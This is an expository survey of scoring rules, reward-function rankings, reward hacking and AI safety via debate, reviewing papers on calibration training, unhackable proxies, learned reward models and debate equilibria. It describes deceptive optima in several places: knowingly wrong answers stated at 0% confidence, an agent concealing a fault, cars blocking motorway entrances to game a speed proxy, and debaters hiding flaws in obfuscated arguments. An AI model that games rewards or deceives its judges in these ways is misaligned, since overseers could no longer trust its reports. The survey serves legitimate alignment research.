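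Friedman (1983), in *Effective Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts*, called a scoring rule "effective" if the expected score always improves as the forecast gets closer to the truth, by some measure of distance. He showed that two common rules are effective, the quadratic rule (equivalent to the Brier rule) and the spherical rule.

Nau (1985), in *Should Scoring Rules be "Effective"?*, objected that strict properness already keeps forecasters near their beliefs in the relevant sense. Effectiveness adds a kind of transitivity, which Nau found hard to justify. A rule that ranks forecasts by their distance from the truth must rank them consistently across different truths. If forecast B beats C when A is true, and A beats B when C is true, then A must beat C when B is true. The logarithmic rule can break this pattern, so it does not rank forecasts by any distance.

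### Two proper rules, two rankings

Every strictly proper rule gives the honest forecast the best expected score, but two such rules can rank the same pair of misreports differently. Suppose the refund system believes the next failure will come from currency conversion with probability 0.6, a server timeout with probability 0.3 and a duplicate payment with probability 0.1. The table lists its honest report and two misreports, with each one's expected loss above the honest minimum.

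| Report | Currency | Timeout | Duplicate | Excess Brier loss | Excess logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lopsided | 0.6 | 0.399 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.375 |
| Vague | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.060 | 0.088 |

The Brier rule ranks the lopsided report above the vague one, and the logarithmic rule does the opposite. Duplicate payments cause one failure in ten, and in those cases the lopsided report has a logarithmic loss of 6.9 and the vague one a loss of 1.6. It is not obvious which misreport is less honest, because the vague one misstates the probability of every cause, while the lopsided one is exactly right about the main cause but puts the probability of a duplicate payment near zero.

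The two rules can also disagree about a yes-or-no event when one forecast is too low and the other too high. Suppose the chance of failure is 10%, and compare forecasts of 1% and 20%. The Brier rule ranks the 1% forecast higher, with an excess loss of 0.008 against 0.010 for the 20% forecast. The logarithmic rule ranks the 20% forecast higher, with an excess loss of 0.037 against 0.144 for the 1% forecast.

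A result in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* by Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) explains the disagreement. Different managers might delay a launch at different thresholds of forecast risk. The 1% forecast leads a manager with a 5% threshold to launch when a delay was right, and the 20% forecast leads a manager with a 15% threshold to delay unnecessarily. Every proper rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted average of such managers' losses. The Brier rule weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic rule gives more weight to those near 0% and 100%. A forecast that does at least as well as another at every threshold therefore does at least as well under every proper rule. If each forecast does better than the other at some thresholds, proper rules can rank them differently.

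Switching from one proper scoring rule to another can reverse the ranking of two forecasters, even if both are honest. Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, proves that all proper rules produce the same ranking of two forecasters if one knows everything the other knows, both use correct models, and neither model contains estimation error. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking may depend on the rule.

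In one of Patton's examples, one forecaster sees a signal about small, regular movements in a quantity, and another sees a signal about rare crises that push it sharply down. Both make the best use of what they know. The crisis forecaster scores better under rules that give more weight to errors at low values, and the other scores better under rules that give more weight to errors at high values. For real forecasts of US inflation, squared error ranks the Federal Reserve staff first, a survey of professional forecasters second and a consumer survey third, but these rankings switch under other rules that are equally valid for forecasts of an average. Patton concludes that forecasters should know in advance exactly which rule will be used to score them.

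There are exceptions. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) studies forecasts of compositions, which are lists of shares that add up to 1. For one kind of average composition, every consistent rule ranks any two forecasters the same way.

In practice, popular rules often agree closely. Bickel compared them on a Stanford exam in which students gave a probability to each of four possible answers. Over five years and 1,030 students, the rankings by total quadratic score and total logarithmic score had a correlation of 0.991. On individual questions, the correlation was as low as 0.906. But Merkle and Steyvers (2013), in *Choosing a Strictly Proper Scoring Rule*, argue that this agreement comes from comparing only a few popular rules. When they applied many different strictly proper rules to forecasts of world events, the conclusions varied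 greatly.

The disagreement affects an optimizer directly when it cannot give the honest forecast. A system that believes the risk is 10% but can only answer "about 1%" or "about 20%" would choose "about 1%" under the Brier rule and "about 20%" under the logarithmic rule. Martin and colleagues studied a similar problem with simulated financial returns. For some models that could not reproduce the process behind the data, optimizing for a given rule produced the model's best forecasts by that rule, as one would expect. This could fail for a model with a fixed average, which could not shift its forecasts to allow for extreme returns.

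### Why accuracy cannot rank honesty

For one forecaster with a fixed belief, a strictly proper rule gives a simple total order. The only honest report has a lower expected loss than every other report. No positive margin separates it from the rest, because a report can differ from the belief by an arbitrarily small amount.

This order no longer holds when forecasters have different beliefs. Suppose the true chance of an event is 90%. An ignorant forecaster honestly reports 50%. An informed forecaster believes 90% but reports 80% to make the risk look smaller. Under the Brier rule, the honest forecaster's excess loss is (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16, and the dishonest forecaster's is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01. Every other strictly proper rule also ranks 80% above 50% here, by the blending argument.

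No score based only on forecasts and outcomes can rank every honest forecast above every dishonest one. A report of 80% is honest from someone who believes 80% and dishonest from someone who believes 90%, but such a score treats the two reports identically. A developer who compares whole models by their average accuracy may therefore choose the less honest one.

Luck also matters, because a strictly proper rule makes honesty optimal only in expected loss. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that an event has a 90% chance. Claiming certainty gives a lower loss than honesty nine times out of ten (0 against 0.01) and a higher loss the tenth time (1 against 0.81). Honesty is slightly better on average, at 0.09 against 0.10. But best-of-n on a single question with a known answer will usually return an exaggerated forecast. The developer benefits from the honest optimum only by averaging over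 many questions before selecting.

### Forecasts that change what happens

All the results so far assume that the forecast does not affect the event. If it does, the term p(1 − p) in the Brier equation is no longer fixed, and a forecaster can lower its loss by making the outcome more predictable.

Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and 20% with it. No forecast for these patients can be accurate, because a forecast above 70% triggers the extra care and lowers the risk to 20%, while any other forecast leaves it at 90%. Forecasting exactly 70% gives the lowest expected loss, but these patients then don't receive the extra care.

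Asking for two forecasts, one with the extra care and one without, does not remove the problem. Honest answers of 20% with the care and 90% without it lead the hospital to provide the care, and the expected Brier loss is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the forecaster instead claims that the risk with the care is above 90%, the hospital withholds it, and the accurate 90% forecast has an expected loss of only 0.09. The false claim is never tested, so strict properness does not even make honesty the best choice here.

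Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is general when there is only one forecaster. If the decision-maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can ensure both honest forecasts and the best action.

Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and score each by how much it beats the average of the others. With two forecasters and the Brier rule, each one's expected advantage is the other's squared error minus its own. The term p(1 − p) appears in both losses and cancels, so a forecaster can gain only by being more accurate than its rival about the action the hospital takes, not by steering the hospital towards a predictable outcome.

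Hudson proves that it is then an equilibrium for every forecaster to report honestly, and that the decision-maker takes the best action in every equilibrium. The proof requires a suitable way of combining conflicting forecasts, such as using only the most favourable forecast for each action, and assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Among rules that are symmetric across outcomes, across actions and across forecasters, only zero-sum rules of this kind work.

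Even so, the guarantee is strict only for the chosen action. A forecaster loses nothing by misreporting the effects of an action that nobody takes, unless the error is large enough for a rival to exploit. Hudson shows that choosing partly at random can extend the strict incentive to other actions, and that the decision-maker can exclude unacceptable actions from the random choice.

In a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson trained models whose forecasts influenced a decision-maker. Under ordinary scoring, accuracy across all actions rose and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results levelled off early. Under zero-sum scoring, both continued to improve. Zero-sum scoring also reduced manipulation that a model had already learned, and it worked fastest when the two competing forecasts came from slightly different versions of the same model.

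### Training language models with scoring rules

Language models often answer questions with more confidence than their accuracy justifies. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train them to give an answer and a confidence q, the stated chance that the answer is correct. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), gives 1 point for a correct answer and then subtracts the Brier loss of the confidence. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

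p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

For any answer, the expected reward is greatest when the stated confidence q equals p, the answer's true chance of being correct, and it is then p². The best policy is therefore to give the answer most likely to be correct and state that chance, as Damani and colleagues prove.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier loss alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier loss with the logarithmic loss brings this problem back. A model whose best answer has a 50% chance of being correct would average −0.19 points by giving that answer with 50% confidence, and 0 points by giving a knowingly wrong answer with 0% confidence. The wrong answer scores higher on average unless the best answer has more than about a 65% chance of being correct. The proof extends to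 other proper scoring rules with bounded losses, if correctness has enough weight.

RLCR gives its highest expected score to an honest output, but it doesn't rank every honest output above every deceptive one. A model that is right 80% of the time and always claims certainty averages 0.60 points, while a model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence averages 0.49.

Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Their calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence. Ordinary training for correct answers gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37, while RLCR gave 62.1% and 0.03. On six other sets of questions, the error averaged 0.21 after RLCR, 0.46 after ordinary training, and 0.40 before either kind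 of training. The RLCR model still sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be correct.

A model can have low calibration error without reporting all the information it has about its own reliability. For example, a model with 62.1% accuracy could give 62.1% confidence for every answer and have no calibration error, even if it could distinguish its guesses from its other answers. Its Brier loss would be 0.235. The RLCR model's loss was 0.21, so its confidence carried some information about individual answers, but not much.

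A later test found a larger loss of accuracy. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three models on mathematics problems, and all three were less accurate with RLCR than with ordinary training, by 0.6, 2.0 and 7.4 percentage points. The largest loss was in a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters. These results are consistent with the theorem, because it describes the best possible policy and these models fell short of it.

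Lee and Lee's own method also asks the model how confident it is in its reasoning. It adds one penalty if this figure differs from the stated confidence in the answer when the answer is right, and another if the figure is high when the answer is wrong. These penalties mean that honest confidence is no longer optimal. If both have a weight of 1, a model that is right half the time earns the most by stating 40% confidence in its answer. Yet all three models ended up better calibrated with this method than with RLCR. On unfamiliar kinds of questions, their calibration errors were 0.16, 0.17 and 0.19, compared with 0.20, 0.22 and 0.28 with RLCR. This is probably because models trained with RLCR remain overconfident, so a reward whose optimum is too cautious brings their stated confidence closer to their actual accuracy than a reward whose optimum is honest.

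## Reward functions with the same best policy but different rankings

A forecaster gives one probability and receives one score, but an AI agent that repairs a payment program takes many steps, such as running tests, editing code and reporting to the manager, and a reward function assigns a number to each step. The agent's current situation is called its state, and its rule for choosing the next step in each state, which may involve chance, is called its policy. A policy's expected reward is the total it earns on average, usually with later rewards counting for less. A reward function therefore ranks policies by their expected reward, as a score ranks outputs. Two reward functions can agree on the best policy but rank the others differently.

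### Two kinds of equivalence

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines two ways reward functions can be equivalent in a given environment. Two reward functions have the same optimal policies if the same policies get the most reward under both. They have the same ordering of policies if both rank every pair of policies the same way, ties included.

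Suppose the refund agent has three policies to choose from, and compare three reward functions:

| Policy | Intended reward | Rescaled reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate and document the fault | 10 | 21 | 10 |
| Admit that there is a fault | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Conceal the fault | 0 | 1 | 7 |

The rescaled reward orders the policies as intended, so it also has the intended optimal policy. The learned reward has the same optimal policy but a different ordering. If the agent can't carry out the investigation, admission scores higher than concealment under the intended reward, but lower under the learned one. Skalse and Abate prove that pairs of rewards with the same optimal policy but different orderings exist in every environment except one with a single state and two actions.

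The weaker equivalence is enough for some purposes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that a developer who just wants to compute an optimal policy needs only a reward function with the right optimal policies. The developer must still find one of those policies.

Two reward functions order all policies the same way exactly when a combination of three changes turns one into the other:

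- Multiply every reward by the same positive number.
- Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step. Here γ is the discount factor, by which rewards shrink with each step of delay. Over a whole run, the additions cancel out except for −Φ(starting state), which no policy can affect.
- Shift reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same.

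The reward function can vary much more if only the optimal policies must stay the same. The best actions in each state must remain the best, but every other action can be worse by any positive amount. Changing those amounts can reorder the policies that aren't optimal.

The third change preserves the ordering only while the environment stays the same. Suppose the manager discovers half of all concealed faults. One reward function gives 0 for concealment in every case. Another gives −10 if the manager discovers the fault and +10 otherwise, which also averages 0. Both give 3 for an admission, so admission scores higher than concealment under both. If the manager becomes busier and discovers only one fault in ten, concealment averages +8 under the second reward function, which is more than the 3 for admission.

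Comparing the numbers in two reward functions says little about their rankings. Multiplying a reward function by a tiny positive number and by a tiny negative number gives two functions that are almost identical numerically but order policies in opposite ways. Skalse and Abate therefore use STARC metrics (short for "standardised reward comparison"), which first remove the differences that do not affect the ordering and then measure the distance d that remains. Suppose a developer replaces policy A with policy B because B earns at least as much under the learned reward. Then

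loss of intended reward ≤ U × (best − worst intended reward) × d

where U is a constant for the environment. This bound covers every such replacement, including those far below the top, and d is zero only if the orderings match. But two reward functions with identical orderings in one environment can be as far apart as the metric allows in another, even if the two environments behave differently in only one state.

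Demonstrations of good behaviour may also fail to determine the ordering. Skalse and Abate show that observing all the actions an optimal expert might take reveals which policies are optimal, but usually not how the others rank. Perfectly honest demonstrations would therefore not show whether a clumsy admission is better than a skilful lie. A learner with unlimited data can recover the whole ordering from an imperfect expert, if the expert's choices follow a known formula under which worse mistakes are rarer.

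### Rankings that no reward can express

Some rankings are impossible to produce with rewards for individual steps. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, study Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state, and not on anything earlier. They consider three ways to specify a task:

- a set of acceptable policies
- an ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
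- an ordering of trajectories, where a trajectory is one particular sequence of states and actions

A designer can require all acceptable policies to earn the same maximum reward, or only require each of them to earn more than every unacceptable policy. The second requirement is a total-order guarantee for policies. Abel and colleagues prove that for each way of specifying a task, there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

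Suppose two managers separately ask the refund system whether the program is ready, and the only requirement is that both get the same answer. If each answer earns a reward of its own, regardless of the other, then

reward(yes, yes) + reward(no, no) = reward(yes, no) + reward(no, yes)

The two consistent policies therefore can't both outscore the two inconsistent ones. Abel and colleagues give an abstract version of this example, in which the agent must take a different action in each of two states. Scoring both answers together avoids the problem, because each combination can then get any score. The problem therefore affects step-by-step rewards but not reward models that score complete outputs.

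Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward function could express some of the sets. More sets were expressible when acceptable policies only had to beat unacceptable ones than when they also had to earn equal rewards. Sets of very different policies were harder to express than sets of similar ones. Abel and colleagues also give algorithms that efficiently construct a suitable reward function for a known environment or determine that none exists, so a designer can check in advance. But even if a task is expressible in each of several environments, there may be no single reward function that expresses it in all of them.

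### Unhackable rewards

Unhackability, the condition from the 2022 paper by Skalse and colleagues, is weaker than requiring a proxy (a reward function that stands in for the true one) to rank policies exactly as the true reward does. It only requires that no change of policy raises the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. The proxy may still give two policies the same expected reward when their expected true rewards differ.

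This weaker condition is almost as demanding when policies can involve chance. Suppose the true rewards for documenting, admitting and concealing the fault are 10, 6 and 0, and the proxy rewards are 10, 2 and 0. Both rank the three policies in the same order. An agent that documents the fault 40% of the time and conceals it the rest of the time averages 4 under both reward functions. Switching from always admitting the fault to this mixture raises the proxy reward from 2 to 4 but lowers the true reward from 6 to 4.

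The general proof for such mixtures works the same way. If a proxy is unhackable, it shares a best policy and a worst policy with the true reward. Under each reward function, any other policy earns as much as some mixture of those two. If the matching mixtures differ, as they do for admission (60% documentation under the true reward and 20% under the proxy), any mixture between them gives a hack. The matching mixtures must therefore be the same for every policy, so the two orderings are identical. The only exception is a reward function under which all policies earn the same. The paper's abstract says that one of the two reward functions must be constant, but the theorem also allows two reward functions with identical orderings.

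Most agents choose an action separately in each state instead of flipping one coin at the start, so Skalse and colleagues need a different argument for them. A policy's expected reward is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. If two reward functions order policies differently, some small change of policy raises expected reward under one and lowers it under the other. The argument works in any small region of policies, so it still applies if a developer considers only near-optimal policies.

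Skalse and colleagues prove that useful unhackable proxies exist for finite sets of policies by gradually changing the true reward until two policies are about to swap places in the ranking. The two policies then tie, so the resulting proxy no longer distinguishes them, but it doesn't reverse any rankings. In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

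A developer choosing between ten finished models also has a finite set of policies, but training passes through a continuous range of them. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if it disagrees with the true reward only in how it ranks an elaborate policy that training would never discover.

### Correlation under a base policy

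Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider unhackability clearly too restrictive. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it matches the true goal in ordinary behaviour. Average speed, for example, is a reasonable measure of traffic flow when people drive normally. Their definition of a proxy requires only that it correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions of a base policy. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In their traffic simulation, self-driving cars blocked the entrances to a motorway, which raised the average speed but left other cars waiting indefinitely.

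This definition gives almost no weight to rare outputs, but an optimum-only guarantee may apply only to rare outputs. In the earlier example with the KL penalty, the plain and deceptive answers make up almost all of the base model's outputs, and the deceptive one scores higher. The correlation between score and honesty under the base model is therefore almost exactly −1, so the scorer fails the test even though its top-scoring answer is honest.

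For a proxy that passes, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Each gain is measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The term χ² measures how far the new policy is from the base policy. If the new policy always gives an output whose base probability was p, then χ² is 1/p − 1. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 and the new policy always gives an output that the base policy gave 5% of the time. The formula then rules out a loss only if the proxy gain is at least 1.9 standard deviations. If the output's base probability was one in a million, the required gain is about 436 standard deviations.

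The formula suggests subtracting a penalty based on χ² during training. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in four simulations and on a language model. All five policies trained on the proxy without a penalty earned less true reward than the base policy. In a simulation of insulin treatment, the base policy scored −72,600, the policy trained without a penalty scored −599,000, and the best version of their penalty scored −47,600. Penalizing changes to individual actions did not help in that simulation, because slightly lower doses added up to dangerous glucose levels. For the language model, the scores were 16.37 for the base model, 9.16 without a penalty, 16.81 with the usual KL penalty and 16.94 with theirs.

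### An accurate reward model can still lead to a bad policy

Developers usually judge a learned reward function by its average error on test data. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) ask whether a low error guarantees a good policy. They measure failure by regret, which is 0 for the best policy under the true reward and 1 for the worst.

A small enough error does guarantee low regret if the data give every action in every state some probability. Lukas Fluri explains the result in a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong. For an agent that makes the same choice repeatedly, the condition for keeping regret below L simplifies to

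average error < (probability of the rarest action in the data) × L / √2

where the error is a fraction of the true reward's range. If the rarest answer makes up one billionth of the data, keeping regret below 0.1 requires an average error below about 7 in 100 billion. The researchers show that no condition of this form could be more than √2 times as lenient.

Developers normally have to accept a much larger error. Suppose they allow an average error of up to 1%, and a bad policy uses only actions that make up less than 1% of the data. A learned reward function could give all those actions the maximum reward and be correct about everything else. Its average error would be below 1%, yet no policy would score higher than the bad one. Fluri's example is a chatbot that gives harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space. A reward model could wrongly favour this style with almost no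 effect on its test error, because the style hardly ever appears in the data.

Collecting different data does not always help. If there are 100 bad policies that share no actions in any state, then in any dataset at least one of them accounts for at most 1% of the data. No data distribution is then safe at that error limit. The same could easily be true of deceptive answers, since a model can mislead in many languages, formats and tones.

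A KL penalty doesn't remove the problem either. If a model always gives an answer that the base model gives once in a billion attempts, the penalty is only about 20.7 times its weight, because it grows with the logarithm of the answer's rarity. A large enough mistake in the learned reward can outweigh that penalty. Fluri and colleagues prove a version of this result for standard training on human preferences, provided that every prompt has a bad answer that the base model is sufficiently unlikely to give.

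These worst-case results prove that some reward function with a low test error leads to a bad policy, but not that ordinary training would learn that function. Fluri calls them weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes systems.

### Errors that do no harm

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, argue that ranking every output correctly is often unnecessary. They analyze policy gradient, the usual family of algorithms for training language models with rewards. In their simplest setting, where training on one output does not directly affect another, each output has a number called a logit that determines its probability, and

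rate of change of an output's logit = its probability × (its score − the current average score)

Training makes an output less likely if it scores below the average for the model's outputs, and in idealized training that average never falls. So if the average is 5, it hardly matters whether a deceptive answer with a score of 3 outranks an honest one with a score of 2, because training makes both rarer. This can fail if a low-scoring output resembles high-scoring ones so closely that training on them makes it more likely too.

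Errors on very rare outputs are also harmless if training is short enough, because the formula multiplies each error's effect by the output's probability. The apparent conflict with Fluri and colleagues arises because they consider a policy that fully optimizes the learned reward, whereas Shang and colleagues limit the length of training. The longer the training, the rarer an output must be for Shang and colleagues' guarantee to hold. In the simplest setting, each additional unit of training time lowers the permitted probability by a factor of about 22,000.

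Some scoring errors even speed up learning. Suppose a mediocre output and the best one both score above average, but the mediocre one is much more common at first, so it gains probability faster. Shang and colleagues prove that training can then stall near the mediocre output for an arbitrarily long time. In a small numerical experiment, the best output scored 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. Training first moved almost all the probability to the mediocre output and then stalled. When the researchers wrongly scored the mediocre output −1, training moved probability directly to the best one.

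This result also shows that a total order does not always stop deception from becoming more likely during training. Suppose the best output is the only honest one. It outscores every deceptive output, but its probability still falls at first while the mediocre output, which is deceptive, becomes dominant. The earlier proof that a total order cannot increase the odds of deception covers the final result of training with a KL penalty, but not every stage of every training algorithm.

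Partial credit can cause the same stall. Shang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. When the model initially found one instruction much easier than the other, it sometimes learned only the easier one if it got half a point for each, but could learn both if it was rewarded only for following both. In other cases, partial credit succeeded where all-or-nothing rewards failed. A score that adds points for usefulness to points for honesty gives partial credit to useful deceptions, so it might cause a similar stall.

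The researchers also tested whether reward models that rank answers more accurately lead to better training. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination. Ranking accuracy was the share of test questions on which a reward model scored the preferred answer above all the rejected ones. The researchers treated scores from a separate reward model, ArmoRM, as the true quality of each answer. An adjusted measure, which excluded mistakes in which every rejected answer scored below the language model's average, usually predicted the improvement in quality better than plain accuracy did. But the rank correlations with that improvement stayed below 0.4 for every version of the measure, and some were negative. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models, predicted the improvement even less well than accuracy on the training prompts.

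These correlations are good evidence against choosing a reward model by its ranking accuracy alone. They are weaker evidence against seeking a total order for honesty, because all 13 reward models made ranking errors, and the experiment did not measure how often the trained models deceived.

### From quality to honesty

The impossibility results apply to honesty with little change. They hold for any true reward, including one that gives 1 for an honest output and 0 for a deceptive one, as long as the state description includes what the system believes.

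The positive results are harder to use. The theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues requires knowing how well the score correlates with honesty, and the bound from Fluri and colleagues requires knowing the score's average error relative to a true measure of honesty. Measuring either one takes reliable labels, but human raters may mistake a persuasive deception for an honest answer. Developers can check the labels on questions where they know what the system believes, but what they find may not hold for other questions. Laidlaw and colleagues and Shang and colleagues both avoided this problem in their language-model experiments by treating another reward model as the truth, so the experiments show which methods raise the scores that model gives, but not whether those methods make a system more honest.

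A scoring error that improves quality can also harm honesty. For example, the repaired refund scorer gives the deceptive answer 4 points. A developer might lower the plain answer's score from 5 to 0 so that training does not stall at that answer. The average score then starts at 0.2, because 5% of the base model's answers are deceptive. The deceptive answer scores well above that average and is 50 million times as common as the documented answer, so training moves towards deception first.

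## What the debate theorems guarantee

Human raters can miss a persuasive deception, so debate adds an opponent that earns points by exposing it. Several theorems prove that honesty wins such debates under stated conditions, but each requires at least one debater to play perfectly or almost perfectly. A theorem's implications for real training depend on which debater that is and how much error the theorem allows.

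### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the original version:

1. Two AI models see the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum.

Suppose two debaters are asked whether the refund program works. One says yes, and the other says no, because refunds in yen come out wrong. The first replies that a rounding function handles yen, and the second responds that line 212 calls an older version of that function. The manager can settle the dispute by reading line 212, without understanding the rest of the program.

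A debate follows one line of argument, so a debater can win by refuting a single point. The proposal depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question, whose answer may vary with the subject and the judge.

### Perfect play on both sides

The main theorem concerns PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an extremely long time. For any such problem, there is a fast judging procedure under which perfect play by the debaters leads to the right answer.

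One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose the first debater states how many primes there are below about a million and how many of those are in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong, and the second debater picks a half with a wrong count. The first debater then splits that half in the same way. After 20 rounds they disagree about one number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

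If the false total comes from misclassifying one number, the second debater has to pick the half containing that number in every round. After one wrong choice, the debate ends at a true claim and the liar wins. Over 20 rounds, a debater that chooses correctly 95% of the time catches the lie in only 36% of debates (0.95²⁰), and one that guesses catches it about once in a million. The theorem's guarantee holds only for optimal play, so it doesn't cover these weaker debaters.

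A debate score also depends on the opponent. A debater who claims the same false total loses every time against a perfect opponent but wins almost every time against one that guesses. Whether a debater is "close to the maximum" therefore depends on both how well it plays against its opponent and how well that opponent plays.

Irving and colleagues raise this problem themselves. Practical systems can't play perfectly, so what matters is how they behave near the equilibrium, the point where neither debater can gain by changing its strategy alone. They hope that debaters there will sometimes miss arguments but won't try to mislead, though they call this "far from a solid argument". Much depends on whether the judge gives more credit for a better argument or for pointing out a flaw.

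Training might also cycle between honesty and deception. Once both debaters are honest, they may lose the ability to expose lies, and then lying is rewarded again. If the judge only declares a winner, a losing debater has a reason to risk a misleading argument. A graded score could discourage such risks when they lower the debater's average score.

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) define a debate as truth-promoting if every equilibrium leads to a correct answer. In their simplest model, the world is a list of features and the debaters take turns revealing true ones. Each debater answers with a number from 0 to 1 and scores higher the closer that number is to the judge's final estimate. If the right answer depends on at most N features and each debater can reveal N, the debate is truth-promoting, because either debater can reveal everything relevant.

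This model also gives a near-optimum guarantee. Against an opponent that answers truthfully and reveals all the relevant features, an answer that is off by 0.1 scores exactly 0.1 below the maximum. This holds only if the judge draws perfect conclusions from the evidence and the debate is long enough.

Suppose three switches are each equally likely to be on or off, and the question is whether an odd number are on. Each debater may reveal one switch. After seeing two switches, the judge still considers both answers equally likely. Both debaters know the truth, yet the only optimal answer is 0.5. A debater that truthfully answers 1 loses half a point to one that answers 0.5, so even the top-scoring answer is dishonest in this case.

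### Whether honesty is the only equilibrium

Debate theorems often show that honesty is always a winning move, but not that it is the only one. Under this guarantee, the weakest of the five, deception may tie for the best score. Researchers Abram Demski and Rohin Shah examined this gap in a discussion of Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*.

Demski assumes that every dishonest argument has a "defeater", an explanation that would show the judge what is wrong with it. The judge rules after every statement. A debater gains 1 point for an apparently decisive rebuttal and loses 2 if the opponent then rebuts it. A debater who concedes loses no further points. If both debaters are honest, one who switched to lying would gain 1 point and then lose 2, so a debater with nothing true left to say should concede.

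Honesty is then an equilibrium, but there may be others, because honest arguments may also have misleading rebuttals that convince the judge. Shah argued that the outcome depends on whether such exchanges end. If every line of argument soon reaches an honest statement with no convincing rebuttal, the honest debater gets the last word, and honesty is the only equilibrium in the ordinary zero-sum game. If every statement has a convincing rebuttal, dishonesty is also an equilibrium.

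Demski called honesty in the zero-sum game an "extremely weak equilibrium" when a debater can always continue the exchange by lying. Suppose a debater gains 1 point for a rebuttal and loses 1 if the opponent answers it. A lie then averages 1 − c points, where c is the chance that the opponent exposes it. This average is zero against an opponent who exposes every lie and positive against any other. If the loss is 2 points, the average is 1 − 2c, which is positive only if the opponent misses more than half of all lies.

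The larger loss also discourages honest rebuttals. Shah pointed out that a debater facing a lie might concede because a second lie could defeat its honest reply. Replying is worthwhile only if the chance of that defeat is below 50%. Demski agreed that this was a serious problem.

Shah then argued more generally that if every statement has a convincing rebuttal, nothing in the game distinguishes honest statements from dishonest ones. No scoring rule based on the judge's verdicts can then make honesty the only equilibrium. Demski accepted this for sufficiently capable debaters. The remaining hope was that honest rebuttals would be easier to find during training, but this would affect which strategies training reaches without changing the game's equilibria.

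### Flaws that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano described a further problem in *Debate update* (2020), after testing debate with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

For example, the product of two very large primes is not prime, and a quick test can show this, but no known method finds the two factors in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. A dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime, divide all the smaller numbers into ranges, and claim for each range that it contains no factor. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false but cannot tell which.

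The 2018 theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. A winning reply exists, but real debaters can't find it.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by requiring the debater that makes the claim, here called the proposer, to write out every step of its reasoning in a form that people could check. The other debater, the critic, points to one step as false, and the judge checks only that step. In the basic version, the number of human judgements stays constant however long the reasoning is.

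The theorem guarantees that an honest debater who plays well, with realistic computing power, wins against every opponent, including one with unlimited computing power. If human judgements vary, an honest proposer with a true claim wins at least 60% of the time, and a proposer with a false claim wins at most 40% of the time against an honest critic. Repeating the debate widens that gap.

The paper gives the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The proposer excludes a study and predicts that 75% of raters would find a serious flaw in it. If the critic objects, raters look at that study, and the proposer wins if about 75% of them find a serious flaw.

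This version also requires that small errors in individual judgements have a limited effect on the conclusion. A constant K measures how much these errors can add up, and the number of human judgements grows with K². The constants in the proof are far from practical. Even at K = 1, the judge would collect about 20 million ratings of the disputed step.

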